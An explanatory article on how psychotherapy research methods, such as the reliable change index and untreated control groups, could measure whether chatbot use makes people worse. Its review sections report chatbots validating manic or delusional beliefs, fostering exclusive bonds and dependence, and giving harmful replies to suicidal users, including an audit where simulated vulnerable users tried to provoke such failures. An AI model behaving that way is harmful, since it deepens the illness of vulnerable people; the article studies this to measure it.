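# Measuring psychological deterioration from chatbot use with the methods of psychotherapy research

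## What counts as a negative effect, in therapy and in chatbot use

Psychotherapy helps on average, but some patients finish worse off than they began. *No pain, no gain revisited* (2024) cites an estimate of 5 to 10 percent of adults in clinical trials. Since the 1960s, researchers have tried to count these patients, work out whether the therapy or something else made them worse, and find out why therapists and trials so often miss them. Chatbots now raise the same questions because many people tell them about their low moods, their marriages and sometimes their plans for suicide.

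Companion chatbots, such as Replika and Character.AI, offer a relationship with a friend, a partner or an invented character. Wellbeing chatbots, such as the early example Woebot, offer mental health support. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take on any task, and people also use them widely for support. Most chatbots now run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24 and 48.7 percent of users turned to language models for their mental health. Much of this use is unsupervised, meaning that people start, continue and stop without a clinician or researcher monitoring them.

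### How the question began

The first good evidence that therapy can make people worse came from a debate about whether it worked. In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck claimed that patients recovered no more often with psychotherapy than people do without it, and his critics could find little evidence against him in the studies of the time. In 1966 the American psychologist Allen Bergin re-examined seven such studies. In each, the treated and untreated groups had changed by about the same amount on average, but results varied much more among the treated patients. *Negative Effects From Psychological Treatments* (Barlow, 2010) quotes Bergin's description of the pattern, in which untreated people clustered around a modest improvement while treated people ranged "from marked improvement to marked deterioration".

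An average can hide this. Suppose ten untreated people each improve by two points on a symptom scale. Of ten treated people, five improve by eight points and five worsen by four. Both groups improve by two points on average, so anyone comparing the averages would conclude that the treatment did nothing.

Treatment in Bergin's seven studies lasted from several months to several years, so he doubted that the bad results were temporary. By 1971 he had thirty studies with similar findings, and he wrote that deterioration was "much too common to be ignored".

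Barlow points out weaknesses in this evidence. Bergin had no statistical test of whether the spreads differed. The groups often differed in severity at the start, which alone might have made their spreads differ, and many people in the "untreated" groups had found help elsewhere. Nobody could establish afterward who had worsened or why. The support for the finding was that it recurred in unrelated studies. Readers focused on the part that refuted Eysenck and paid much less attention to the part that suggested some patients got worse. In Barlow's view, the larger and better trials of later decades did not correct this, because researchers kept reporting average change and the percentage of patients who improved, and both figures can hide a minority who got worse.

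In his comparison, Bergin also assumed that everyone agrees which direction is "worse". Strupp and Hadley (1977) questioned this in *A tripartite model of mental health and therapeutic outcomes*, arguing that the patient, the therapist and society each judge an outcome from their own standpoint and can disagree about the same one.

### Terms

Someone who says that "therapy made her worse" may mean that she is worse, that the therapy caused the decline, and perhaps that the therapist conducted it badly. Researchers need a separate term for each claim because each requires different evidence.

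| Term | Meaning | Example in chatbot use |
|---|---|---|
| Negative effect | Any unwanted consequence of a treatment or product for the person using it, whether or not symptoms rise | Shame at relying on a chatbot |
| Deterioration | A change for the worse between two measurements of symptoms or functioning, whatever caused it | A depression score that rises over three months of use |
| Attributable deterioration | Worsening that would not have happened without the treatment or the chatbot | The same rise, in someone who would otherwise have stayed level |
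| Non-response | No meaningful improvement after treatment | A score that stays where it was |
| Adverse event | An unwanted occurrence during treatment or use, whatever its cause | A stay in hospital during a month of heavy use |
| Adverse reaction | An adverse event that the treatment or product caused, in the judgement of whoever assessed it | A relapse after the chatbot urged the user to stop taking medication |
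| Side effect | An adverse reaction to treatment that the therapist delivered correctly | Perhaps: dependence on a chatbot that behaves as its makers intend |
| Malpractice reaction | An adverse reaction to treatment that the therapist delivered badly | Perhaps: self-harm after a reply that breaks the product's own safety rules |

Rozental, Castonguay and colleagues (2018), in *Negative effects in psychotherapy*, use "negative effects" for any potentially harmful event, including a worsening of symptoms whose cause is unknown. Other researchers use the term only for events that the therapy caused. The difference matters when comparing figures, because a count of all the harmful events during treatment will nearly always be higher than a count of those the treatment caused.

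It takes a good deal of evidence to show that a treatment caused an event that happened during it. The CONSORT guidelines, which tell researchers how to report trials, reserve "adverse reaction" for events with a well-established causal link to the treatment, according to *Comparing physicians' and patients' reporting on adverse reactions in randomized trials*, an analysis of acupuncture trials. That link is hard to establish for a single patient in talking therapy, whose life may get worse for other reasons. However, *Adverse effects of psychotherapy*, the plan for a systematic review, treats "severe adverse events", after which a patient needs some form of intensive treatment, as requiring action whatever their cause.

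A patient's symptom score can rise even when treatment has worked. Bloch-Elkouby, Eubanks and colleagues (2019), in *The Difficult Task of Assessing and Interpreting Treatment Deterioration*, describe an argument by the psychologists Sona Dimidjian and Steven Hollon. Some conditions get steadily worse without treatment, so a therapy that slows the decline has succeeded even if the patient ends with more symptoms than before. Other conditions tend to clear up without treatment, so a therapy that leaves the patient only partly recovered may have done harm even though her scores improve. Deterioration is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, which has to be judged against what would have happened without the therapy.

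Researchers disagree less sharply about whether non-response counts as a negative effect. Curran et al., in *How Does Therapy Harm?*, insist that failure to benefit from therapy does not imply harm. Rozental and colleagues are less sure where harm begins, and suggest that a lack of progress might be just as detrimental to the patient. Both views seem right, but about different people. Someone with a mild complaint loses little from a month of chatbot use that doesn't help, but someone with severe depression who would otherwise have seen a doctor that month may lose a great deal, even though no scale will show a change.

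Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues also describe a case that tests nearly every term in the table. L., a man of 60 with a long history of depression, completed thirty sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. He ended worse on two questionnaires, one about symptoms and one about problems with other people. Both changes were too large for measurement error to be a likely explanation, according to the reliable change index, which compares a change in score with the error expected in it. His therapist had followed the treatment manual. L. was very satisfied with the therapy, and he thought he had got worse because it was ending. He had plainly deteriorated, but if his own explanation is correct, the cause was losing a treatment he valued. Losing a companion chatbot has had a similar effect. In a study of 58 people that Diel and colleagues summarise, users of a chatbot called Soulmate told interviewers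 that losing it when its makers shut it down was like the death of a loved one.

Michael Linden, a German psychiatrist and psychologist, contributed most to separating side effects from malpractice. Linden starts with any unwanted event, then asks whether the treatment caused it, and only then whether the therapist applied the treatment properly. In an interview with The Carlat Report, a psychiatry newsletter, Linden described side effects as adverse reactions to correctly applied therapy, common to all psychotherapies, and excluded therapists' mistakes and boundary violations from the term. The distinction matters in practice because the two problems call for different responses. Better training or discipline can reduce malpractice, whereas patients need to be warned about side effects and therapists need to watch for them. *Assessing the unwanted*, a 2019 review of questionnaires on the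 subject, therefore recommends one instrument for side effects and another for malpractice and unethical conduct.

This distinction is much harder to make with chatbots, because "correctly applied" presupposes a standard. A wellbeing chatbot that delivers a fixed programme of exercises can have one, but a general-purpose chatbot has at most its developer's rules for how it should behave. Nobody has diagnosed the user or agreed on a treatment, so there is no particular goal against which to judge whether a reply is correct. This is why the last two rows of the table are marked "perhaps".

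### Three awkward cases

A woman with a fear of dogs might begin exposure therapy, in which patients deliberately and gradually face what they fear, and by the fourth week be sleeping badly and have a higher anxiety score. By the twelfth week she can walk through a park. If she is assessed in the fourth week, she has deteriorated because of the therapy, but by the twelfth she no longer counts as having deteriorated. Since her therapist followed the method, the bad nights count as a side effect in Linden's scheme. Rozental and colleagues recommend that researchers measure at several points and follow patients up afterwards, and they observe that most have measured deterioration only once.

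Therapists have been both too wary of distress during treatment and too ready to accept it. Barlow, who trained in the 1960s, recalls that psychoanalytic and behavioural teachers alike warned against provoking more than mild anxiety, for fear of damaging the patient. Around 1970, researchers began to show that this fear was misplaced by trying more intensive exposure with severe phobias. Rozental and colleagues suspect that some clinicians and researchers make the opposite mistake and assume that every bad spell is a stage of recovery. A therapist can at least compare a patient's distress with what would be expected from the treatment. A person who feels worse after a month of nightly conversations with a chatbot has no treatment plan for judging when the feeling should pass, and may continue in the hope that it is part of getting better.

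Therapy might help a depressed man recover and learn to say no to people, after which his wife, who liked him better before, leaves him. His symptom scores would show improvement, and his therapist would probably consider the treatment a success, but his wife would call it a disaster. He might grieve for the marriage and still not regret the therapy. Rozental and colleagues mention a milder case, in which relatives or coworkers dislike a patient's new assertiveness. They suggest interviewing people close to the patient and comparing clinicians' ratings with patients' own.

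More informants will not resolve the disagreement, though, because the same event can be unwanted by one person and not by another. If a negative effect is an unwanted consequence for the person in treatment, the divorce counts only to the extent that the man himself regrets it, and his wife's loss is a real harm of a different kind. Researchers could reasonably choose a wider definition, but they cannot add the man's judgment to his wife's and report the total as one rate of harm.

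The last case is a widow who talks to a companion chatbot every evening. She feels less lonely than she has for a year, but by spring she has stopped going to her choir. She has improved on one measure and declined on another. If researchers ask only about loneliness, they will count her among the people the product helped.

It is harder to say whether the chatbot took her away from the choir. She might already have been withdrawing when she started using it. A study of 3,843 adolescents, cited by Diel and colleagues, gives some support to that order of events. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence did not predict later anxiety and depression. However, the result may not apply to widows, and the study measured the adolescents at only two points in time. Diel and colleagues add that bonds with chatbots can be good for people, and that no one has yet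 checked the questionnaires for "AI dependence" against clinical assessments. If the widow were in therapy, her therapist would probably ask about the choir. The company that runs her chatbot can see that she logs in every evening, which could look like satisfaction with the product, but no one is assessing her from what Strupp and Hadley describe as the clinician's perspective.

### What researchers have measured so far

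Pressure to measure harm from chatbots has grown quickly. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots reinforced the suicidal thoughts of users who went on to kill themselves. The American Psychological Association and the World Health Organization have issued warnings, regulators in the United States and Britain have said that mental health applications built on language models should be safe, and several American states have passed laws restricting AI in mental health. Diel and colleagues, who list these developments, also cite a 2025 OpenAI estimate that more than a million ChatGPT users, about 0.15 percent, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions. The estimate counts distressed users regardless of whether ChatGPT contributed to their distress, and with so many users one would expect a large number even if chatbots did no harm.

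Their review, which appeared in August 2026, is the broadest survey of the harm literature up to late 2025. A scoping review maps what kinds of research exist on a subject and does not try to estimate an effect. The team searched five databases, ran a further search by hand, found 3,137 records and kept 119 articles. (Diel, Torous and colleagues' *Publisher Correction* (2026), issued in September, puts four interchanged figures back in order and alters no number or finding.)

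Few of the articles the reviewers kept measure a change in anybody. Thirty-two are conceptual, which means they describe possible harms without collecting data. Another 29 concern the use of chatbots for mental health support, and 18 of those are vignette or benchmark studies, in which researchers send a chatbot invented messages from a distressed person and grade the replies. Of 36 articles on emotional dependence, 19 are correlational studies at a single point in time, which can show that lonely people use chatbots more but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Six of the seven articles on "AI psychosis", a popular label for delusions that seem to grow in conversation with a chatbot, are conceptual, and the seventh is a benchmark study. The remaining 15 articles include a few experiments and provide what the reviewers consider the strongest evidence in the collection,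 but they examine whether people think and study less well after handing mental work to a chatbot.

The reviewers write that they found no randomised trials, which seems inconsistent with their description of a trial with 981 participants. They presumably mean that they found none designed to test for harm. They left out articles mainly about benefits, included preprints, and did not grade the quality of what they found, so their review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

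Their three raters independently decided which articles to include and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa understates agreement when nearly all the records are obvious rejections, as they were here. Still, the raters split on 78 articles, and on 43 of these they disagreed about a question of definition, whether the article was mainly about harm to mental health.

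The review also shows that earlier reviews of chatbots in mental health mostly cover products that a research team supplied, often with a clinician involved. The reports of suicide, delusion and dependence, however, mostly concern people using general-purpose chatbots by themselves.

### A bad reply is not yet a harmed user

Vignette studies, which test chatbots with invented messages, have established that chatbots can respond badly to people in trouble. In the studies Diel and colleagues gathered, chatbots usually gave adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but they misjudged the severity of some cases and sometimes gave inconsistent or potentially harmful replies. The reviewers give two reasons why such replies may not translate into harm. The invented messages may not resemble what real users write, especially since testers normally start a new conversation while real users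 bring months of history. A person who receives a bad reply may also ignore it. The one survey in this part of the collection suggested that regular users seldom encountered harmful content.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) partly closed the first gap. In its system, SIM-VAIL, one language model plays a troubled user, the chatbot under test replies, and another model grades the replies. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief or drawing it into an exclusive bond, which makes 30 profiles. Each of nine chatbots had three conversations with every profile, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each. The grading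 model scored replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

Concerning replies were widespread. Scores were highest with simulated psychosis and mania and lowest with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they rose as conversations went on. Scores were lower when the simulated user pursued the same aims without any vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 was next best, averaging 3.02, and Grok 4 scored worst. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions mostly did better than older ones from the same company, with Grok the exception.

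The "VAIL" in the name stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", the idea that validation or reassurance that is harmless to most people can reinforce the habit of mind that keeps a particular person ill. A chatbot that warmly takes a manic user's grand plan seriously is responding roughly as it would to anyone with a plan. Linden's distinction between side effects and malpractice is hard to apply to such a conversation, because no single reply may be a mistake. Single replies still affect what follows, however. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a milder one and let the exchange continue, the chatbot's later replies remained less concerning over the five further turns they tracked.

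To check the grading model, Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 clinicians rate a sample of the exchanges. The clinicians' ratings correlated with the model's at 0.49 and with one another's at 0.41. The researchers reasonably take this as evidence that the automated scores are at least as reliable as a second clinician's opinion. But clinicians reading the same few lines agree only loosely about what is concerning, so the standard the model matched is itself imprecise.

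This is a careful comparison of chatbots' conduct, but its scores are not rates of harm, and Weilnhammer and colleagues warn against using them to predict what will happen to an individual user. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, which most real users are not trying to do. The researchers also reached the models through developers' interfaces, without the memory and extra safeguards that consumer products may have. More fundamentally, the audit covers only what the chatbot writes, because a simulated user has no depression to get worse. A concerning reply leads to deterioration attributable to the chatbot only if a real person in a vulnerable state receives it and believes it or acts on it, and her symptoms or daily life then worsen more than they would have anyway.

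Chatbot use can also cause harm when no single reply is bad. The widow might talk with a chatbot every evening for a year and leave the choir because of it, even if the chatbot scores only 1 out of 10 on every kind of risk.

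## Telling real worsening from noise on a symptom scale

Researchers usually measure whether a chatbot user has got worse by giving her the same symptom questionnaire twice and subtracting one score from the other. A depression questionnaire typically asks how often in the past two weeks she slept badly, felt hopeless and so on, and a higher total means more symptoms. If her score rises four points, from 8 in January to 12 in March, she may still be no more depressed than she was.

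### Why scores move on their own

A chatbot user may tick "several days" in January and "more than half the days" in March for the same amount of bad sleep, because she is in a hurry or because the true answer lies between the two boxes. Psychologists call this measurement error. A questionnaire's reliability, a number from 0 to 1, is the proportion of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them. The rest is measurement error.

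Her mood may also have really dipped in March and recovered by April. The March score would then be accurate, but two measurements aren't enough to tell whether the dip was one of her usual ups and downs or the start of a longer decline.

People who score very high on a given day will, as a group, score lower next time even if none of them has changed, because measurement error pushed more of their scores up than down. This is regression to the mean. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, use a standard formula for the best estimate of a person's true score: T = r × X + (1 − r) × M, where X is the person's observed score, M is the group's average and r is the reliability. If the average is 8 and the reliability 0.84, someone who scores 20 has an estimated true score of about 18. Her second score will probably be about two points lower even if she hasn't improved. Natural fluctuation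 adds to the effect, since a person who seeks help in the worst week of a bad spell will often feel somewhat better a month later.

Therapy patients tend to start near their worst, and many trials admit only people who score above a cut-off. Their symptom scores therefore tend to fall even without treatment, which hides some deterioration and makes improvement look more common than it is. Chatbot users who start near the average don't show this drift. The scores of those who start when they feel unusually well tend to rise, which can look like harm from the product. Someone who downloads a companion app when they feel unusually bad resembles a therapy patient, so researchers need to know when and why people started using the chatbot.

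Change is also hard to measure in people who start at either end of the scale. A patient who starts at the maximum can't score any worse, even if she deteriorates. Rozental and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,866 patients in which only 1.9 percent were close to the maximum, though they think the share may be much higher in some groups. Chatbot users from the general public are more likely to score near the minimum. Someone who starts at zero can only stay there or go up, so the scale can't show improvement, and any later error in her answers will look like worsening.

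### The reliable change index

The psychologist Neil Jacobson and two colleagues proposed the reliable change index in 1984. Jacobson and Truax published the version that became standard, which includes a correction by two other researchers. Here is that version applied to a depression questionnaire with a standard deviation (the spread of people's scores) of 5 and a reliability of 0.84.

1. Each score is a true score plus an error. The reliability is the true scores' share of the variance (the standard deviation squared), so the errors' share is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16.
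2. The standard deviation of the errors, known as the standard error of measurement, is therefore 5 × √0.16 = 2 points.
3. A change between two scores contains two errors. If they are independent, their variances add, and the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²) = 2.83 points.
4. The reliable change index is the person's change divided by 2.83. If her true score has not changed and errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the index will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in 95 cases out of 100.
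5. Multiplying back, 1.96 × 2.83 = 5.54, so a rise must exceed about 5.5 points before error alone becomes an unlikely explanation.

Since scores are whole numbers, researchers would count a rise of six or more as reliable deterioration. The woman who went from 8 to 12 has an index of 1.41, which is too low to count. This does not prove that she stayed the same. Blampied calls such results "indeterminate" in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, a 2022 defence of the method.

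Jacobson and Truax developed their index with improvement in mind. They tried it on 30 couples in marital therapy, for whom a change of up to 9.83 points on a satisfaction scale could be measurement error. One couple's score fell from 80 to 60.5, about twice that much, but the summary of results counts them as "unimproved or deteriorated", the same category as couples who had stayed about the same.

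Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot for three months and none of them truly changes. Measurement error alone will push 5 percent of them past the threshold, half in each direction, so researchers will count about 250 people as reliably worse and 250 as reliably better. *Modelling the CTT RCI (Reliable Change Index)* (2025) gives the conditions for this: each person has two scores, people are independent of one another, and both true scores and errors are normally distributed. Under these conditions, a study that finds 2.5 percent of users "reliably deteriorated" has found only what measurement error would produce if no one had changed.

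The figure of 250 is for a cross-section of people, and regression to the mean changes it greatly for groups with a particular starting score. Take 10,000 unchanged people who all start at 20, where the average is 8. On the same assumptions, only about 30 should look worse and about 910 should look better. If all 10,000 start at 8, about 210 should look worse and about 210 better. If they all start at 3, about 400 should look worse and none better, because a score of 3 cannot fall by six points. A reported deterioration rate of 2% would therefore be several times what noise produces among patients who start at 20, but slightly less than what it produces among users who start at 8.

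Real worsening is also easy to miss. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 truly get worse by five points and the rest don't change. The index will pick out about 85 of the 200, along with about 245 people whose scores rose by chance. The researchers can see that 330 is more than the 250 they would expect by chance, but only about a quarter of those 330 people are actually worse, and the researchers can't tell which ones from the scores.

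People who receive no treatment usually exceed the 2.5 percent. *Feasibility and Preliminary Efficacy of Web-Based and Mobile Interventions* (Economides, Bolton and colleagues, 2022) tested three short self-help courses on working adults in Britain and compared them with 94 people who received no treatment. In the first two weeks, 7.5 percent of the untreated group reliably deteriorated on a depression scale and 4.4 percent on an anxiety scale. Between then and the one-month follow-up, 3.4 percent deteriorated on depression and 10.2 percent on anxiety. Each percentage represents three to nine people, so the differences may be due to chance. But the study also began during a national lockdown and ended as restrictions eased, and some of these people had probably had a bad few weeks for personal reasons. The researchers excluded anyone whose starting score was too close to the top of the scale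 to show reliable deterioration, which removed some of the people who were worst off.

### One in 17 or one in five

In *When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index*, Andrew McAleavey (2021) argued that the index protects researchers from mistaking noise for change but misses too many real changes, and that it leads to wrong conclusions more often than simpler methods do. The *Supplement to: When (Not) to Rely on the Reliable Change Index* (2023) applies this argument to the PHQ-9, a widely used depression questionnaire. With a threshold of 5.2 points, the index detects a true change of five points only 48 percent of the time. It also tends to pick out people whose measurement errors happened to exaggerate their change. When the true change is as large as the standard error of the difference, the index detects it 17 percent of the time, and the measured change in those cases averages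 about 2.5 times the true change.

*One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy* (McAleavey, 2022) applied the objection to a meta-analysis of therapy for depressed young people. The meta-analysis reported that 54 percent of treated patients reliably improved and 6 percent reliably deteriorated. McAleavey calculated that 19 percent got worse, although readers could easily take the 6 percent figure as the total.

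The calculation measures changes in score in units of the standard error of the difference. If these changes follow a normal curve, and scores fell by more than 1.96 units for 54 percent of patients and rose by more than 1.96 for 6 percent, the curve must have a mean of −2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70. Part of that spread is measurement error, which has a standard deviation of 1 in these units. Variances add, so the standard deviation of the true changes is √(2.70² − 1²), or about 2.5. On a normal curve with that standard deviation and the same mean, 19 percent of patients lie above zero, meaning that their true scores rose. In the control groups, scores rose by more than 1.96 units for 13 percent of patients, and the same method estimates that true scores rose for 36 percent.

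| | Reliably improved | Reliably worse | Mean change | Spread of observed changes | Spread of true changes | Truly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 54% | 6% | −2.23 | 2.70 | 2.50 | 19% |
| Controls | 32% | 13% | −0.81 | 2.46 | 2.24 | 36% |

The arithmetic is right, but "truly worse" here includes people who worsened very slightly. On McAleavey's curve, only about 5 percent of treated patients truly worsened by more than 1.96 units. Nearly half of the 19 percent worsened by less than one unit, or under three points on the worked example's questionnaire. McAleavey considers any true deterioration during treatment a serious problem, because patients should not become more depressed. That seems too strict for a rise of half a point, which few patients would notice.

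The result also depends heavily on assuming a normal curve, as McAleavey acknowledges. If instead 54 percent of patients truly improved by four units, 5 percent truly worsened by four, and 41 percent did not change, a study would report the same 54 and 6 percent, even though only 5 percent got worse. Real changes are unlikely to be that tidy, but the example shows that the published percentages alone cannot establish the figure of 19 percent, which comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve between the two thresholds.

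McAleavey also warns that the reliability figures assumed in the meta-analysis have only weak support. This matters less for the treated group, where a measurement error 50 percent larger than assumed would lower the share who truly worsened from 19 to about 16 percent.

Treated patients' rate of worsening was roughly half the controls' rate by either method, but the gap between the groups was 7 percentage points by one method and 17 by the other. A chatbot trial could likewise report a small or a large absolute effect on deterioration from the same scores, depending on which method its researchers chose.

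### Replies and alternatives

Blampied accepts that the index is imperfect but thinks it is still worth using, because it is simple, it often gives similar results to more complicated methods, and no alternative is generally accepted. Blampied mainly disagrees with McAleavey about where the reliability figure should come from. McAleavey would accept only test-retest reliability, which researchers find by giving people the same questionnaire twice within a short time. Blampied replies that many scales have no suitable test-retest figure, so this rule would greatly restrict the use of the index. Researchers often substitute internal consistency, a measure of how well the items on a questionnaire agree with one another at a single sitting. It is easier to obtain and usually higher.

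A higher reliability figure lowers the threshold and lets in more false alarms. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, simulated people who had not changed, using scores with a retest correlation of 0.80, and calculated the index from internal consistency. In samples of 25 with normally distributed scores, the index wrongly classed between 14 and 30 percent of people as changed. The researchers' cut-off was 1.65 in either direction, at which one would expect about 10 percent. (They give the expected rate as 5 percent, which is correct for one direction only.)

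Test-retest figures can instead make the threshold too high, because people may really change between the two sittings and the calculation treats that change as error. In one of the supplement's simulations, real fluctuation raised the threshold from 13.8 to 16.2 points. With a more precise questionnaire and the same fluctuation, it rose from 5.5 to 10.4. The best short-term remedy is probably to calculate the threshold with both kinds of reliability and report both results.

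Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues tested two methods and prefer the Hageman-Arrindell method, the only one that kept false alarms at a rate they found acceptable. It moves each person's change score toward the group's average change, and moves it further when the change scores are less reliable. This is sensible for estimating change, but it is a drawback for counting harm, because when most people improve, it also moves the scores of the few who worsened toward improvement.

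The supplement suggests reporting the probability that the true change was in the direction observed, which is about 77 percent for a two-point rise on the PHQ-9. The calculation assumes that every possible true change was equally likely beforehand, so it does not account for regression to the mean. A patient who started at her worst would be expected to improve, so a two-point rise in her score is stronger evidence of worsening than 77 percent suggests. *Clinically Meaningful Change Reconsidered*, a preprint, proposes a measure called "reliable response", partly because the original index does not account for how severe a person's symptoms were at the start. Other researchers have extended the index to more than two measurements, which would suit studies that can question chatbot users every week.

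### How the rate depends on the threshold and the scale

Two studies can use the same questionnaire but set different thresholds for deterioration. The supplement cites one study that set the threshold for the PHQ-9 at 5.2 points and another that set it at 8.6. For the GAD-7, a seven-item anxiety questionnaire, *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* required a change of 3.70 points, while *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* (Lehr, Freund and colleagues, 2024) required 2.51. A three-point rise on the GAD-7 would count as deterioration in the second trial but not in the first.

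The 1.96 cutoff is a convention. Blampied notes that some investigators use 1.645 because they find 1.96 too strict. In the worked example, using 1.645 lowers the threshold from 5.5 to 4.7 points and raises the number of unchanged people who appear to have worsened from 250 to 500 in 10,000.

In their trial, Lehr and colleagues applied several criteria for deterioration to the same people. They recruited German-speaking adults from the general public who were prone to repetitive negative thinking, meaning worry and rumination that they found hard to stop. One group took an online gratitude course with a coach, and the other waited. After three months, the researchers counted the people who had deteriorated according to the reliable change index, and also those whose scores had risen by at least 30 percent.

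| Outcome | Criterion for worsening | Course (of 100) | Waiting (of 98) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive negative thinking | Reliable change | 11 | 14 |
| Repetitive negative thinking | Rise of 30% or more | 3 | 6 |
| Depression | Reliable change | 13 | 22 |
| Depression | Rise of 30% or more | 13 | 21 |
| Anxiety | Reliable change | 11 | 14 |
| Anxiety | Rise of 30% or more | 10 | 16 |

Across the rows, 3 to 13 percent of people who took the course got worse, compared with 6 to 22 percent of those who waited. Worsening was less common among people who took the course in every row, but the rows give very different estimates of how common it is.

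The two criteria give different results for repetitive negative thinking because people started with high scores on that scale, averaging 38 out of 60. A 30 percent rise from 38 is more than 11 points, while reliable change required only 4.59. On the anxiety scale, people started at about 9, so a 30 percent rise is a little under 3 points, close to the threshold for reliable change. A percentage criterion would be a poor choice for ordinary chatbot users with low scores. A rise from 3 to 4 on a depression questionnaire is a 33 percent increase, but it could result from a one-point change in a single answer.

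The waiting group also shows some sign of regression to the mean. To enter the trial, people had to score above 33 for repetitive negative thinking. On that scale, 27 of those who waited reliably improved and 14 reliably worsened. On depression, which had no entry score, 19 improved and 22 worsened. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because anxiety had no entry score either, yet 25 improved and 14 worsened. Many of those waiting had also read self-help books, which may have helped some of them.

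### What else a chatbot study would have to measure

A study would need to measure loneliness, time with other people, sleep, and how firmly users hold unusual beliefs, because measuring only depression would miss much of what people fear from chatbots. To apply the reliable change index to each of these, researchers need a standard deviation and a reliability figure, preferably from people like the ones they are studying. Blampied stresses that a questionnaire's standard error of measurement varies with the sample.

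Real worsening is easiest to identify for loneliness and sleep. Psychologists have published reliability figures for established loneliness questionnaires, the best known being the UCLA Loneliness Scale. For sleep, Lehr and colleagues used the Insomnia Severity Index, and they give reliability figures for all their scales in a supplement. Scores on the index had a standard deviation of about 5.4 at the start of their trial. If its retest reliability in chatbot users were 0.84, a score would have to rise by about six points to count as real worsening.

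Changes in human contact are harder to judge because the obvious measure is a count of meetings or hours, not a set of questions. Retest reliability applies to a single count, but internal consistency doesn't. People also see more of their friends in some weeks than in others, so researchers would need several weeks of records to establish what is normal for each person. The social scale that Lehr and colleagues used measures whether people feel that support is available, not how often they see others, so the widow who stopped going to her choir might give the same answers as before.

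Clinicians can measure unusual beliefs with the Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales, which they complete by interviewing the patient and which include a rating of conviction. *Integrated Trauma-Focused Cognitive-Behavioural Therapy for Post-traumatic Stress and Psychotic Symptoms* derived reliable-change thresholds for these scales from a clinic's records of 627 clients. The thresholds probably do not apply to the general public, because most chatbot users would score zero, their scores would vary much less than patients' do, and the most important change to detect is a new delusion in someone who had none. Having a trained interviewer speak to each user would also be expensive in a large study.

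Measuring more outcomes produces more false alarms. With five outcomes and a 2.5 percent error rate on each, about 12 percent of unchanged people would look reliably worse on at least one if the errors were independent. Researchers can limit this by naming one main outcome in advance or by setting stricter thresholds, though stricter thresholds miss more of the people who really did get worse. Jacobson and Truax, whose two scales of marital satisfaction sometimes disagreed about the same couple, averaged them into a composite. That works when both scales measure the same thing. But if researchers averaged the widow's loneliness with her choir attendance, her gain on one would cancel her loss on the other, and they would count her as unchanged.

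## Therapy trials: do treated people worsen more often than untreated people?

A symptom scale can show how many people got worse during treatment, but not how many would have got worse without it. Australia's Better Access scheme subsidises psychotherapy, and by 2021 about one in 20 Australians was using it for therapy. *Could negative outcomes of psychotherapies be contributing* (Allison, Looi and colleagues, 2023) discusses an official evaluation of the scheme. In two large studies that followed people over time, between 20 and 40 percent of patients had worse mental health after therapy than before, depending on the measure. Allison and colleagues suggest that this worsening may partly explain why the population's levels of distress and suicide did not fall after the scheme began.

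The figures cannot establish that therapy caused the deterioration. The patients most likely to deteriorate had started with mild symptoms, a pattern that regression to the mean would produce even if the therapy had no effect. In another part of the evaluation, the threshold for deterioration was an effect size of 0.3. On a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 5, that is 1.5 points, whereas reliable change in the earlier worked example required more than 5.5. Some patients would presumably have worsened without therapy. To find out how many, researchers need to compare them with similar people who had none.

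### What an untreated group adds

A randomised trial assigns people to treatment or no treatment by chance, so the two groups should be alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If 13 of 100 untreated people get worse, about 13 of 100 treated people would have got worse without treatment. If 20 of the treated people get worse, the treatment has caused a net 7 extra cases, and if only 6 do, it has prevented a net 7. Measurement error and regression to the mean affect both groups, so they largely cancel out of the difference, although they still distort each group's rate.

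Ebert, Donkin and colleagues (2016), in *Does Internet-based guided-self-help for depression cause harm?*, regard comparing how often treated and untreated people worsen as the most reasonable way to find out whether a treatment causes deterioration, but they warn that most trials are too small for it. Deterioration is uncommon, so researchers would need about 750 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a treatment that raised the rate from 3 to 6 percent. The 18 trials that Ebert and colleagues pooled averaged about 115 people each, with all groups combined.

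*Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* reports a trial that told some people the result of an online depression test and told others nothing. One month later, 5.7 percent of those who received a standard message had deteriorated, compared with 2.9 percent of those who received none. The first rate is nearly twice the second, but the 95 percent confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from a slight reduction in risk to a fourfold increase. By six months the order had reversed, with deterioration in 4.1 percent of the standard-message group and 6.8 percent of the group that received no message.

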